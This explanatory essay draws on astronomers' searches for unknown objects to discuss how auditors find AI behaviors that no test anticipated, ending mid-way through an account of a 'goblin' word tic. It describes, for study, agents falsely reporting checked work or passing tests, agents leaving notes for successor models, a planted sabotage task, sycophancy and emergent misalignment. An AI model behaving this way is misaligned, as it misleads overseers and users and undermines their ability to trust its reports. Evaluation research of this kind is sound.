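# Searching for AI behaviors that no test was written to catch: what astronomers' methods for finding unknown objects can teach

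## Sky surveys and AI audits: the background

A pulsar is the dense remnant of an exploded star, about ten miles across, that sweeps a beam of radio waves around the sky as it spins. Jocelyn Bell, a doctoral student at Cambridge, found the first one in 1967, when nobody was looking for pulsars. She was working on something else and noticed a mark she could not identify while reading pen recordings foot by foot.

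Astronomers still want to make such discoveries, but their telescopes now produce far more data than anyone can read, so they have had to develop other ways to find objects that nobody has described. People who test AI models have a similar problem. Most of their tests measure behaviors that someone thought of in advance, and the models produce too much text for anyone to find the rest by reading it.

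### The first pulsar

Bell was surveying quasars, the very bright cores of distant galaxies. Radio waves from a compact source flicker as they pass through the gas streaming out from the Sun, and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed a radio telescope to pick out quasars by that flicker. Bell Burnell (1979), in *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*, recalled that the telescope's pen recorders drew 96 feet of chart a day and that one scan of the sky took four days. She read all of the chart herself. The group at first chose not to use a computer, partly because they did not yet know how their telescope behaved, and partly because a person can recognize signals of different character, which they thought would be difficult to program a computer to do.

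After a few hundred feet of chart, Jocelyn Bell Burnell could tell a flickering radio source from interference, which came from cars with poorly suppressed ignitions, arc welders and sparking thermostats. Six or eight weeks into the survey, she noticed some "scruff" that didn't quite look like either, and remembered seeing it before from the same patch of sky. A full scan filled 384 feet of chart, and she said in an interview for the University of Cambridge's *Journeys of Discovery* that the scruff took up a quarter of an inch.

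It took the rest of the year to find out what the scruff was. Bell went out to the observatory each day to record that patch of sky on faster-moving paper, to spread out the signal, and for weeks she recorded only receiver noise. On 28 November she got a string of pulses 1⅓ seconds apart. No one knew of a star that could pulse so fast, and Hewish first thought the pulses must be man-made, which Bell Burnell later called a very sensible response.

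The group then worked through the possible explanations. Hewish went back over the old charts and established that the source followed sidereal time, returning with the stars about four minutes earlier each day. A source on Earth would not do this unless other astronomers were responsible for it. The group also considered and dismissed radar echoes from the Moon, satellites in peculiar orbits and a large corrugated metal building just south of the telescope. Two colleagues then picked up the pulses on another telescope with its own receiver, which ruled out an artifact, meaning a signal that comes from the instrument or the data processing rather than the sky. This check nearly failed because the group had miscalculated when the source would come into the second telescope's view, and the pulses arrived five minutes late. Bell Burnell told the University of Cambridge that they would all have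 gone home if the error had been 25 minutes. Another colleague measured how much the lower radio frequencies lagged behind the higher ones, a delay caused by the thin gas between the stars. This placed the source well outside the solar system but inside the galaxy.

Just before Christmas Bell spotted similar scruff in a different part of the sky, and it too was a series of pulses, 1.2 seconds apart. Two more sources followed in January. She also searched several miles of old charts for anything she had missed and found some faint candidates, though none as definite as the first four. A candidate is something that deserves a closer look but that nobody has confirmed. The paper announcing the first pulsar was based on about three hours of observing it.

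The Cambridge survey could easily have missed pulsars. In *Reflections on the discovery of pulsars (pulsating radio stars)*, Bell Burnell collects stories of other astronomers who nearly discovered them. A program that sorted the Cambridge signals into flickering sources and interference would probably have filed the pulsar's "scruff" under interference. She told the University of Cambridge that "we would never have programmed [a computer] to look for something so unexpected."

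### What a sky survey yields

A sky survey systematically records a large area of sky without choosing targets beforehand. Its basic product is the image, and the telescope usually takes many images of the same area through different color filters. Some surveys also collect spectra, which spread an object's light out by wavelength so that astronomers can work out what the object is made of and how it moves. Repeated images give a light curve, the record of an object's brightness over time. Newer surveys also issue alerts, which are short machine-readable notices that something in the sky has changed.

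Offner (2026), in *AI Reaches for the Stars*, reports that astronomers still do many analyses by eye because the data are so complex, and that they depend heavily on experts to check observations for instrument faults. She does not expect this reliance on people to continue as data volumes grow. After its planned upgrade, ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, will cover 1.2 million wavelength channels in a single observation.

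The largest of the new optical surveys belongs to the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, also in Chile. It will photograph the southern sky for ten years, returning to each area about 800 times and collecting some 10 terabytes of data a night, according to the observatory. The planned catalog holds about 20 billion galaxies and 17 billion stars. An early image showed about 10 million galaxies, which Scientific American's *Astronomers Brace for 10 Million Alerts a Night from Rubin Observatory* put at roughly 0.05 percent of the eventual total. Looking at each galaxy in the full catalog for one second, without stopping, would take a person more than 600 years. In *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning*, Michelle Lochner starts with the discovery of the first pulsar and asks how anyone can make a similar discovery when nobody can look at all the data.

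The nightly changes pose the same problem with a deadline, since an exploding star fades. Rubin's software subtracts a template from each new image. The template combines earlier images of the same area taken through the same filter. This leaves only what has changed, such as a star that has brightened, an asteroid that has moved, or a supernova that has appeared. The system issues a public alert for each change within about two minutes. The Rubin Observatory long gave the expected average as about 10 million alerts a night, but its 2026 announcement gives a figure of up to seven million. Spending one second on each of seven million alerts would take one person 81 days of nonstop work.

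Astronomers therefore read the stream through brokers, software services that receive the alerts, compare them with other catalogs, classify them and pass on the ones that seem worth observing further. *RevolIACT* (2026), a proposal for a network of gamma-ray telescopes, treats this as unavoidable because nobody can inspect the streams by eye. The software also has trouble keeping up. The *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026), from a meeting on short-lived events in the sky, puts the limit of one existing system, Kowalski, at roughly a million alerts a night.

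An alert that a broker picks out may still get no follow-up observation. The National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO) offers to point the Very Large Array, a radio telescope in New Mexico, at Rubin alerts that astronomers propose. Under the rules in NRAO's *Rubin Observatory Alerts*, staff consider proposals once a day. An accepted proposal can get up to two minutes on its target in a gap between regular observations, but it expires if no gap opens within 48 hours.

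In late 2026 the alert stream is running, though well short of its planned size. The first public alerts, 800,000 of them, went out on the night of 24 February in a special effort. According to Rubin Observatory's *2026-02-27 Early Operations Update* (2026), the team spent that week repeatedly pointing the telescope at three target fields for which it already had templates. The ten-year survey began at the end of June, as the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026) announced. Much of the sky still lacks templates, and without a template the software has nothing to subtract. Citing the observatory's own documents, Cerati (2026) concludes in *Precovering Rubin Trans-Neptunian Discoveries in Thirteen Years of DECam Archival Data* that the stream cannot run at full scale this year. Cerati's own search returned about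 7.2 million detections for 2026 up to mid-November, roughly what the observatory expects from one night at full scale. The search covered the sky within 20 degrees of the ecliptic, the plane of the Earth's orbit, and left out detections that the observatory had already matched to known Solar System bodies.

The most recent figures are smaller still because the telescope was not observing from 15 to 26 November, while staff repaired the camera's cooling system. Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) lists 23,301 good detections from 17 processed images, nearly all from the first night back. Inspection by eye is still impractical, since the 800,000 alerts from that first February night would take one person more than nine days at one second each.

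### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Most new objects found in a sky survey belong to a kind that astronomers already know. Cerati reports that one search of Rubin data, ending in June 2026, found 2,440 previously unknown bodies beyond Neptune. Astronomers already knew what such a body looks like in the data (a faint point that shifts slowly from night to night along a possible orbit) and had written a program to find them. These bodies were known unknowns, which are things of a kind that someone can describe but has not yet located.

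An unknown unknown is something of a kind that nobody has described. Mantha, Roberts and colleagues use the term in *Accelerating the Search for Rare Gems in Big Data* for objects that volunteers came upon in Galaxy Zoo, an online project for sorting images of galaxies. The first pulsar was also an unknown unknown until the Cambridge group published a description of it. Other astronomers could then deliberately search for regular pulses, and they now know of about 3,000 pulsars.

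Rubin's system labels known Solar System objects in its alerts. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) points out that unknown ones, by definition, carry no such label. An unlabeled alert may come from an ordinary asteroid that no one has cataloged, a flaw in the image subtraction, or a kind of object no one has named, and the missing label does not help tell these apart.

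### How people test AI models

The auditors discussed here mostly examine language models. A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it, and its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many models now work as agents: they run commands, search the web and edit files over many steps with little supervision. The model being audited is called the target model. A transcript is the full record of one conversation or task run, including the commands the model issued to its tools and any reasoning it wrote out. Auditors study transcripts as Bell studied her chart recordings.

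The most familiar kind of test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, such as a few hundred math problems with known answers. Behavior is harder to score than correctness because no simple rule can determine, for example, whether a reply was manipulative. To score behavior, testers commonly use a judge, a language model instructed to read transcripts and score or describe what happened in them. They may also use a language model to design the tests. This model, called an auditing agent, writes its own prompts and scenarios to investigate a target model, and it can change its approach based on the replies.

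Testing a model produces a lot of text. Suppose a team runs 1,000 scenarios ten times each, because a model's response varies from one run to the next. If the average transcript is 5,000 words, which is modest for an agent working on a programming task, the team has 50 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than 400 days to read them all, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Public use produces far more text than any test.

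A judge can read 50 million words, but what it reports depends on its instructions. Suppose the team wants to know how often an agent claims to have checked its work when it has not. They describe this behavior to the judge, which marks each transcript "yes" or "no", and they get a rate, perhaps 120 of the 10,000. They can compare this rate with another model's or see whether it falls after further training. Suppose also that in 40 other transcripts the agent left notes in the files it was editing, addressed to whatever model would work on them next, and that nobody on the team had anticipated this. The judge would correctly mark all 40 "no", and the team would learn nothing about the notes.

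Leaving notes of that kind would be an unanticipated behavior, meaning something a model does that nobody wrote a test, rule or judge instruction to detect. To measure a behavior that already has a name, researchers define it and calculate its rate, whereas an open search for unanticipated behaviors starts with transcripts and, if it goes well, produces a handful of candidates. Researchers then have to find out whether each candidate is real or an artifact of the test setup, much as Hewish's group had to rule out the metal building, and whether it is interesting. They also cannot easily tell how much they missed, because nobody has a list of everything there was to find.

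How far can astronomers' methods for finding unknown objects help people who audit AI models, and what can an auditor claim after a search that finds nothing? Astronomers rely on three methods. They show the data to many people, often volunteers, who flag whatever looks odd. They use programs to rank objects by how much they differ from the rest, and some programs, such as Lochner's Astronomaly, update the ranking as an expert labels a few of the objects. Because telescope time is scarce, they also set priorities for follow-up, the further observation that shows whether a candidate is real and what it is.

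AI auditors have two practices comparable to these. In transcript review, judges read large numbers of transcripts and report anything that seems strange, as well as what they were told to count. In open-ended investigation, auditing agents probe a target model with scenarios they devise themselves, as in Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic.

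## What makes a behavior unanticipated

### Unanticipated by whom

In the earlier example, one team's judge missed the notes that an agent left for its successor, but another team might already have had a test for them. A behavior is therefore unanticipated only relative to someone's tests, and only until someone writes a test for it.

A behavior is unanticipated relative to a particular set of tests, rules and judge instructions if nobody wrote any item in that set to detect it. If the set is the developer's, an outside auditor may still have a test that works, and if it is the auditor's, the developer may already know all about the behavior. The strictest reading includes every test in existence, but it is also the hardest to establish because companies do not publish all their tests. An instruction such as "report anything strange" doesn't count as written to detect a behavior, because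 it names none. If it did count, one sentence in a judge's prompt would make every behavior anticipated. *Hodoscope* (2026), which presents a tool for finding misbehavior in agents' actions, makes a similar distinction. It classes two other tools for analyzing transcripts, Docent and Inspect Scout, as "supervised" because an investigator needs a behavioral signal in mind before using them.

A behavior is unanticipated relative to a set of tests if none of them was written to catch it, even if people had foreseen it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had been discussing the risk for a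 while, and the company's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Yet none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked it, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for it.

### A test for a named behavior

Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, takes the opposite approach. Its process starts when a researcher names and describes a behavior, with example transcripts if there are any (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). One agent interprets the description and works out how the behavior might appear. Another invents scenarios likely to bring it out. An agent then plays through each scenario with the target model, simulating the user and any tool results. Finally, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behavior. Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, which in most of the published experiments is the share of transcripts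 that score 7 or more.

The Bloom team tried the tool on ten "quirks", odd behaviors that they produced in a model by giving it secret instructions. Bloom distinguished the quirky model from the ordinary one in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion. When the team read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the one instructed to. A targeted test can evidently surprise the people who run it, but the surprise is about how often a behavior they had already named occurs.

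### Rare, unfamiliar, hidden and harmful

Astronomers search for both rare and unanticipated objects under the heading of anomalies, so the two are easy to confuse. *SNAD* (2026), from a project that searches for astronomical anomalies, distinguishes them. Its "rare-knowns" are objects of a familiar type with few known members. Its example of an unknown unknown is the gamma-ray bursts that American satellites detected in the late 1960s while watching for secret nuclear tests. If a model switches language in one reply out of a million and a test counts those switches, the behavior is rare but anticipated.

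Unanticipated behavior can also be confused with out-of-distribution input, meaning input unlike the data on which developers built a system. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) named this kind of mismatch as a common cause of unknown unknowns. By contrast, *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, defines them as situations that arise in use, were absent from development and testing, and involve no shift in the data. Instead, the system's underlying workings change. For example, a drone's motor commands and speed might both stay within their usual ranges while a given command produces less speed than it used to.

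The ICLR paper tested this on eight sets of sensor data and found that existing anomaly detectors did much worse without two unrealistic aids, one of which used the correct answers to turn misses into hits. Its own method recovers a model of the system's dynamics and checks whether new data fit it. Nobody can apply that method directly to conversations, but the distinction still applies. For example, an agent may write "all tests pass" after a programming task when the log above shows three failures. The sentence contradicts the log, but its wording is very ordinary, so a program that looks for unusual text may well miss it. The paper's definition is too narrow for language models, though, because it excludes unfamiliar input, and a bizarre prompt may also lead a model to do something nobody thought of.

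A behavior can also be hidden and still be fully anticipated. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure sabotage, among other behaviors. They told the target model to carry out a malicious side task, such as raising the prices of certain flights in an airline's management system, while appearing to do its ordinary work. The judge knew both tasks and what to look for.

Finally, an unanticipated behavior may be harmless, and auditors can judge that only after they have found it. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an auditing agent that writes prompts, sends them to two models, and reports systematic differences. The agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, two of Google's models, use different algorithms for computing Fibonacci numbers quickly, and that Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly names the heroes of its stories Elias Thorne. Neither behavior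 seems worth writing a test for in advance. Other findings matter more. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines to its refusals when people asked about weapons without mentioning self-harm.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a model that gives dangerous medical advice also gives dangerous advice about home repairs. A judge told to mark unsafe advice would mark both, so the behavior is anticipated and the team just hasn't measured it in the second setting. The team may not need to measure it if they can predict it from the first. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models, training them further on a smaller, specialized set of examples that gave bad advice in one field, and counted unsafe answers in others. After a standard statistical transformation, the rates in any two fields fell close to a straight line, and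 roughly the same line fit different models. When the researchers left one model out and predicted its rates from the others, the median R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy.

Behavior is harder to predict when training for one trait changes another. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened 24 traits one at a time and measured the effect on the others. For example, fine-tuning models to be more cooperative also made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. Forecasts of these side effects by Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, correlated with the measured results at only 0.21 to 0.35. Forecasts based on running the same experiment on other models correlated at 0.71. All 24 traits were anticipated, since each had a test, but the links between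 them were often unanticipated.

A behavior can also be too common to be an outlier. Google DeepMind's agent reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ended every response with an extra line break, even when instructed not to. A program that ranks this model's transcripts by how much they differ from one another would never pick out the line break, because every transcript has it. The line break stands out only when the model is compared with a different one. Being unanticipated is therefore different from being an outlier, and a search for either will miss some cases of the other.

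The last case is a behavior that one team plants for another to find. The auditors don't anticipate it, but the people who planted it could write a test for it in minutes. Such exercises are useful because someone knows the answer, but every planted behavior is one that somebody was able to think of. Google DeepMind tried its agent on a model that other researchers had trained to assume that its user was a woman. The agent missed this, but it reported that the model now gave shorter answers with less formatting and no longer pointed out that it was an AI when questions touched on safety. Several of these differences held up when the team spot-checked them. The people who trained the model probably hadn't planned them, so the search seems to have found behavior that neither side anticipated.

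### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known surprise of this kind, in early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found the same effect when they fine-tuned models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model fine-tuned on wrong car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, the first item on its list was robbing a bank.

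By all accounts, emergent misalignment was unanticipated. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that it was discovered by accident, and *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* cites a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends heavily on minor properties of the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to correct the models immediately, but most of the apparent improvement came from a difference in response length.

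Whether emergent misalignment fits the definition depends on the level of description. A single reply that recommends robbing a bank is a familiar failure, and many judges had instructions that would have caught it. But nobody had described the pattern, in which training a model on faulty code makes it hostile on other subjects. A team that fine-tuned a model on code had no particular reason to ask it about money. The pattern was an unknown unknown made up of familiar parts, like the links between traits that Hunter and colleagues measured. Researchers now test for it routinely, so it has become a known unknown.

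Could any method have predicted it? A search for behavior that nobody has specified has to get through three stages:

- Ideation: someone or something forms a hypothesis about what the model might do.
- Elicitation: the searcher finds a way to make the model do it reliably, without putting the behavior there in the process.
- Evaluation: the searcher measures how often and how strongly it occurs.

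(Bloom has a stage of its own called ideation, but it invents scenarios for a behavior that the researcher has already named, which makes it part of elicitation in this scheme.)

Evaluation was no obstacle in this case. Wang and colleagues needed only 44 prompts and a judge. Elicitation was fairly easy too, since ordinary questions were often enough. For rarer behaviors Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, proposes a method that uses the model from before the training as well as the one from after it. Each model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, and the method samples from exaggerated scores:

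amplified = after + α × (after − before), with α greater than zero.

This magnifies whatever the training changed, and the person using it doesn't need to know what that was. Someone still has to read the output and notice that it is odd.

That leaves ideation, where the experts in the survey had failed. Screening the training data for malice would not have been reliable either. According to *Position* (2026), 5.9 percent of coherent answers were misaligned in models fine-tuned on strange aesthetic tastes, and 4.5 percent in models fine-tuned on scatological preferences. It cites a rate of about 4 percent for models fine-tuned on openly malicious code.

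Looking inside the model is more promising. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. They ranked its 2.1 million components by how much more active each became after fine-tuning. The one that most strongly controlled the misalignment responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. It and three components related to sarcasm were among the top 100 even when the team ranked them on the fine-tuning data alone, without the misalignment prompts. A person reading through those 100 might well have worried. The "toxic" component also became more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, while the score on the behavioral test was still zero. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they used the misalignment test to work out which components mattered. They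 acknowledge this, and add that nobody knows how that step would go without such a test.

Their method also needs a model that has already been fine-tuned. To make a prediction before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how far each prompt lay from the center of the planned training data in the original model's internal representation. Closer prompts tended to get more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise predicted alignment scores from activity in the model before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is predictable, and they have a good case that it is possible to predict which prompts will go wrong. However, they selected prompts because an evil answer was possible and instructed a judge to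 score evilness, a choice they could not have derived from the distance alone.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, come closer to simulating the training. They average the original model's internal representations of the training data and add the result to its activity while it answers test questions. The method predicted that one model would name the panda as its favorite animal 25.8 percent of the time, up from 13.4 percent, and after training it did so 30 percent of the time. The method also predicted almost identical rates of unsafe answers after training on secure and insecure code. Actual training produced little difference either (secure code led to slightly more unsafe answers), so this was hardly a test of whether the method can predict emergent misalignment. This method, too, requires test questions about the behavior being predicted.

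All of this work started from the discovery. Ranking internal components comes closest to a method that could have led to the idea. A fair test would give that method to people who had never heard of the effect, along with a model whose strange behavior nobody had published.

### Do tests find only what their authors had in mind?

Google DeepMind's researchers say of standard evaluation that "it can only expose things that you are looking for". Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

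Premise 1: A test reports a behavior only if its prompts lead the model to show it and its scoring rule registers it.

Premise 2: The author of a test chooses the prompts and the rule to suit a behavior that the author can describe.

Prompts chosen to bring out one behavior will often fail to bring out a different one, and a rule for detecting the first will miss the second even when it appears.

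Premise 4: Models do things that nobody has described.

Conclusion: Some of what models do will escape the existing tests, however often anyone runs them.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and the line breaks and Elias Thorne are enough to establish premise 4. Premise 3 is clearly true of Bloom, because its sycophancy score would be the same whether or not the target model also left notes for its successor. Running more scenarios would only make that score more precise.

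Premise 2 is the weak point. A test's author can write broad scenarios and tell a general-purpose judge to report whatever seems odd, without having any behavior in mind. Petri and Google DeepMind's agent both work partly this way. In 50 runs on each pair of models, the agent produced nearly 50 findings, none of them listed beforehand. The history of astronomy also supports the objection. *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data* (2016) reproduces a tally of 17 major discoveries, of which seven came from testing a prediction and ten were made by chance during experiments with other goals. Bell's telescope was an instrument for finding quasars. An observation made for one purpose can serve another if someone keeps the full record and looks at it with an open mind, which isn't possible when a benchmark stores only the scores.

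The objection defeats the general claim that no test can find what its author did not foresee, but the argument still holds for targeted tests, which make up a large part of ordinary evaluation. Open-ended searches are also limited by their authors' choices, though less visibly. Google DeepMind told its agent to look for differences that were systematic, general and interesting, and a second model then chose the most interesting findings, so anything a language model would rate as dull is likely to be dropped. The agent also could detect only the behavior its own prompts brought out, and for the model that treated every user as a woman, those prompts did not bring out the behavior that mattered. Vague findings are also easy to overrule. Some of OpenAI's testers said that the sycophantic GPT-4o "felt" slightly off, but they had no measurement to weigh against the good test results and the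 users who liked it, and the company released the update.

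## Oddities noticed by people

Like OpenAI's testers, volunteers who sort pictures of galaxies often can't say what is odd about a picture. Since 2007, though, the volunteers have been able to post the picture online and ask what it shows. Two posts from the first weeks led astronomers to kinds of object that nobody had described.

### How Galaxy Zoo worked

The Galaxy Zoo website opened in July 2007 with nearly a million images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. Volunteers took a short online lesson, then classified randomly chosen galaxies one at a time by clicking on a shape from a fixed list, such as spiral or elliptical. At one point more than 70,000 answers arrived every hour. By the end of November an average of 40 people had looked at each galaxy, according to the Isaac Newton Group's *The Galaxy Zoo and Hanny's Voorwerp*.

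Because many people classified each galaxy independently, the astronomers could tell how far to trust each combined classification. A galaxy that 38 of 40 people call a spiral is more likely to be one than a galaxy that splits them evenly. In *Galaxy Zoo*, Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2009) judged the combined classifications about as accurate as those in catalogs made by professionals, which contained roughly a tenth as many.

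But the buttons could record only what the astronomers had thought to ask. Someone who saw a strange object next to a spiral galaxy could only click "spiral". The discoveries came from the project's forum, where people could post a picture and write whatever they liked about it. The astronomers had set up the forum because volunteers were sending them more questions than they could answer. *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* (2014) argues that the forum's community would not have developed without the simple clicking task.

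### Hanny's Voorwerp

Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, had just classified the galaxy IC 2497 as a spiral when she wondered what else had been in the picture. According to The Awl's *The Story of Hanny, So Far*, she clicked the back button and saw a bluish smudge below the galaxy. In mid-August 2007 she posted the image and asked what the blue stuff was. Forum members named it Hanny's Voorwerp, from the Dutch word for "object". Other volunteers had seen it before her, but *Galaxy Zoo* (2011) records that she was the first to ask about it. The volunteers who said nothing had still done their task correctly, because IC 2497 is a spiral.

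Accounts differ on how quickly the astronomers reacted. Alex Szalay, one of the astronomers, said the post didn't really catch scientists' attention until around Christmas, according to Science News' *Galaxy Zoo's blue mystery (part I)*.

At first they could not tell how far away the smudge was. Nobody had taken its spectrum, so it might have been a small cloud in our own galaxy or something enormous at the edge of the visible universe. It shone brightly through one of the survey's five color filters and hardly at all through the others. Starlight covers a wide range of wavelengths, whereas glowing gas gives off most of its light at a few specific ones, so the smudge was probably gas. A colleague observing on La Palma, in the Canary Islands, then took a spectrum, which showed that the cloud was at the same distance as IC 2497 and therefore huge.

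In Galaxy Zoo's *What's the blue stuff below?* (2008), the team guessed that the blue cloud was forming stars rapidly. Readers replied with other blue blobs they had found, and Chris Lintott, one of the team's astronomers, ruled these out because they were about equally bright in every filter.

Further observations also counted against the team's guess. Lintott and colleagues found that the gas was very highly ionized, meaning that radiation had stripped several electrons from many of its atoms. A quasar could do this, because gas falling toward its central black hole shines intensely, but IC 2497 showed no sign of a quasar. Either dust was hiding the quasar from Earth but not from the cloud, or the quasar had faded. If it had faded, the cloud would be a light echo, still lit by radiation that had left the galaxy long before.

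The most energetic X-rays pass through dust, so astronomers could test the first explanation. Schawinski, Evans and colleagues (2010), in *The Sudden Death of the Nearest Quasar*, observed the galaxy with two X-ray satellites. A quasar strong enough to light the cloud should have produced about 8 × 10⁴⁴ ergs per second in one X-ray band, but they measured 4.2 × 10⁴⁰, about 1/19,000 of that. They concluded that the quasar had faded by a factor of at least 100, and probably more than 10,000, within the last 70,000 years. They published this more than three years after van Arkel's post.

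Once people knew about the first cloud, they could look for others like it. Bill Keel, a member of the science team who was active on the forum, led a search that found more than forty.

A program might also have found the Voorwerp. Lintott and colleagues point out that it is clearly unusual in the survey's brightness measurements, which were available before van Arkel saw the picture. But someone would have had to use the program to rank the survey's objects by color and then look at the top of the list.

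### The Green Peas

Van Arkel also started the second discovery, as a joke. On 12 August 2007 she posted a picture of a small, round, green object under the title "Give peas a chance". Others added their own, and in four months they had collected about 300 pictures without defining a pea as anything more specific than small and green.

In December Kevin Schawinski, one of the project's astronomers, explained elsewhere on the forum that such an object was a galaxy with very strong light from doubly ionized oxygen (oxygen that has lost two electrons). A volunteer checked the pictures against their spectra and found 67 with that feature. In February another volunteer posted six criteria. For example, the oxygen line had to be the highest peak in the spectrum, and any hydrogen peaks had to be narrow, because wide ones might indicate a quasar. In March a third volunteer showed the others how to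 query the survey's public database, so they no longer had to wait for peas to turn up at random.

By July 2008, 105 people had written 1,193 posts in the thread, though 13 of them had written almost four-fifths. One volunteer's list had grown to 248 candidates. But the volunteers could not settle the borderline cases and lacked the training to study the objects as a group. Posting had nearly stopped. Carolin Cardamone, then a graduate student at Yale, took over the analysis that month.

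Cardamone, Schawinski and colleagues (2009), in *Galaxy Zoo Green Peas*, compared about 100 of the volunteers' peas with 10,000 ordinary galaxies and 9,500 quasars at similar distances. They looked for limits on color that would keep the peas and exclude the rest, and settled on five. One of them is

r − i ≤ −0.2,

where r and i are an object's magnitudes in the red and near-infrared filters. A lower magnitude means a brighter object, so a pea has to be at least 20 percent brighter in red than in near-infrared. (Peas look green because the survey's pictures display the red filter as green.) Applied to every galaxy with a spectrum in the right range of distances, the five rules returned 251 peas.

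The survey's software had classified 215 of the 251 as stars because they are too small to show any shape in its images. The survey had selected only seven of the 251 for a spectrum as presumed galaxies. A search for odd galaxies among the objects labeled "galaxy" would have missed most of the class.

Cardamone and colleagues had good enough spectra for 112 peas. Eighty were small galaxies forming stars so fast that they would double their stellar mass within hundreds of millions of years. Most of the others contained an active black hole or a mix of black hole activity and star formation. The volunteers had found a real class, but their description also fit objects of a different kind. The color rules also miss similar galaxies at distances where the oxygen light falls outside the red filter.

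### Asking volunteers for oddities

Van Arkel came across both objects while doing something else. In 2023 the Galaxy Zoo team started a project, Galaxy Zoo: Weird & Wonderful, in which the task was to find oddities. Mantha, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Citizen Scientists' Eyes*, used the project to compare the images that people find interesting with those that a program flags as unusual.

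The team trained the program on 250,000 images from the Subaru Telescope in Hawaii until it could generate realistic pictures. The program then summarized each of 1.5 million real images in 128 numbers and tried to rebuild the image from them. Images with worse copies got higher anomaly scores. Differences between pixels made up 80 percent of the score, and the rest came from differences in features the program had learned to use to tell real images from generated ones. The top 1 percent, about 15,000 images, went into the project. The team added about 185,000 more at random from the rest, so most of the images the volunteers saw had not been chosen for their anomaly scores.

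About 2,000 volunteers looked at the images, 16 at a time, with the instruction "Click on any galaxies which are particularly interesting to you." At least ten people saw each image. The team calculated the share of viewers who clicked on it, giving double weight to votes from people with experience of the main Galaxy Zoo project. Volunteers also tagged and discussed about 3,000 of the images on a message board.

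Zooniverse, the platform that hosted the project, reports that at least five volunteers chose each of some 24,800 images. They agreed most about common and striking things, such as colliding galaxies. Gravitational lenses, in which the gravity of one galaxy bends the light of another behind it into faint arcs, drew less agreement but longer discussions. Counting experienced volunteers' votes twice moved lenses up the ranking. One volunteer tagged six images as possible white dwarfs, the small, dense remains of dead stars, and at least one was a known white dwarf. Mantha and colleagues therefore advise against discarding images that few people chose, since one person who recognizes an object may be enough.

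The program's anomaly score had no appreciable correlation with the volunteers' choices, partly because the volunteers passed over artifacts that the program scored highly. Experts inspected samples from a group of high-scoring images that few volunteers had chosen, and found that more than 95 percent were artifacts, such as colored streaks and patches of noise. These images were unusual, as their scores indicated, but the program could not identify them as useless. It was better at filtering out ordinary images, and the team proposes using it to decide what people should look at. Even so, a filter that removed 80 percent of the galaxies in Rubin's planned catalog would leave 4 billion. A filter tuned to the images that most volunteers choose would also miss some rare kinds of objects, including the possible white dwarfs.

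The study is better evidence about rare objects than about unknown ones. The categories it reports, from mergers to supernova candidates, were all familiar to astronomers, and the team left expert checks of the tagged objects for later. The team also asked people what interested them, which may differ from what is new.

### The goblins

People have noticed odd behavior in AI models in much the same way, by chance. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces one case from the first reports to the cause.

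The case began after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175 percent more often than before the launch, and "gremlin" 52 percent more often. This didn't seem especially alarming, since a goblin in a metaphor is harmless and can even be charming.

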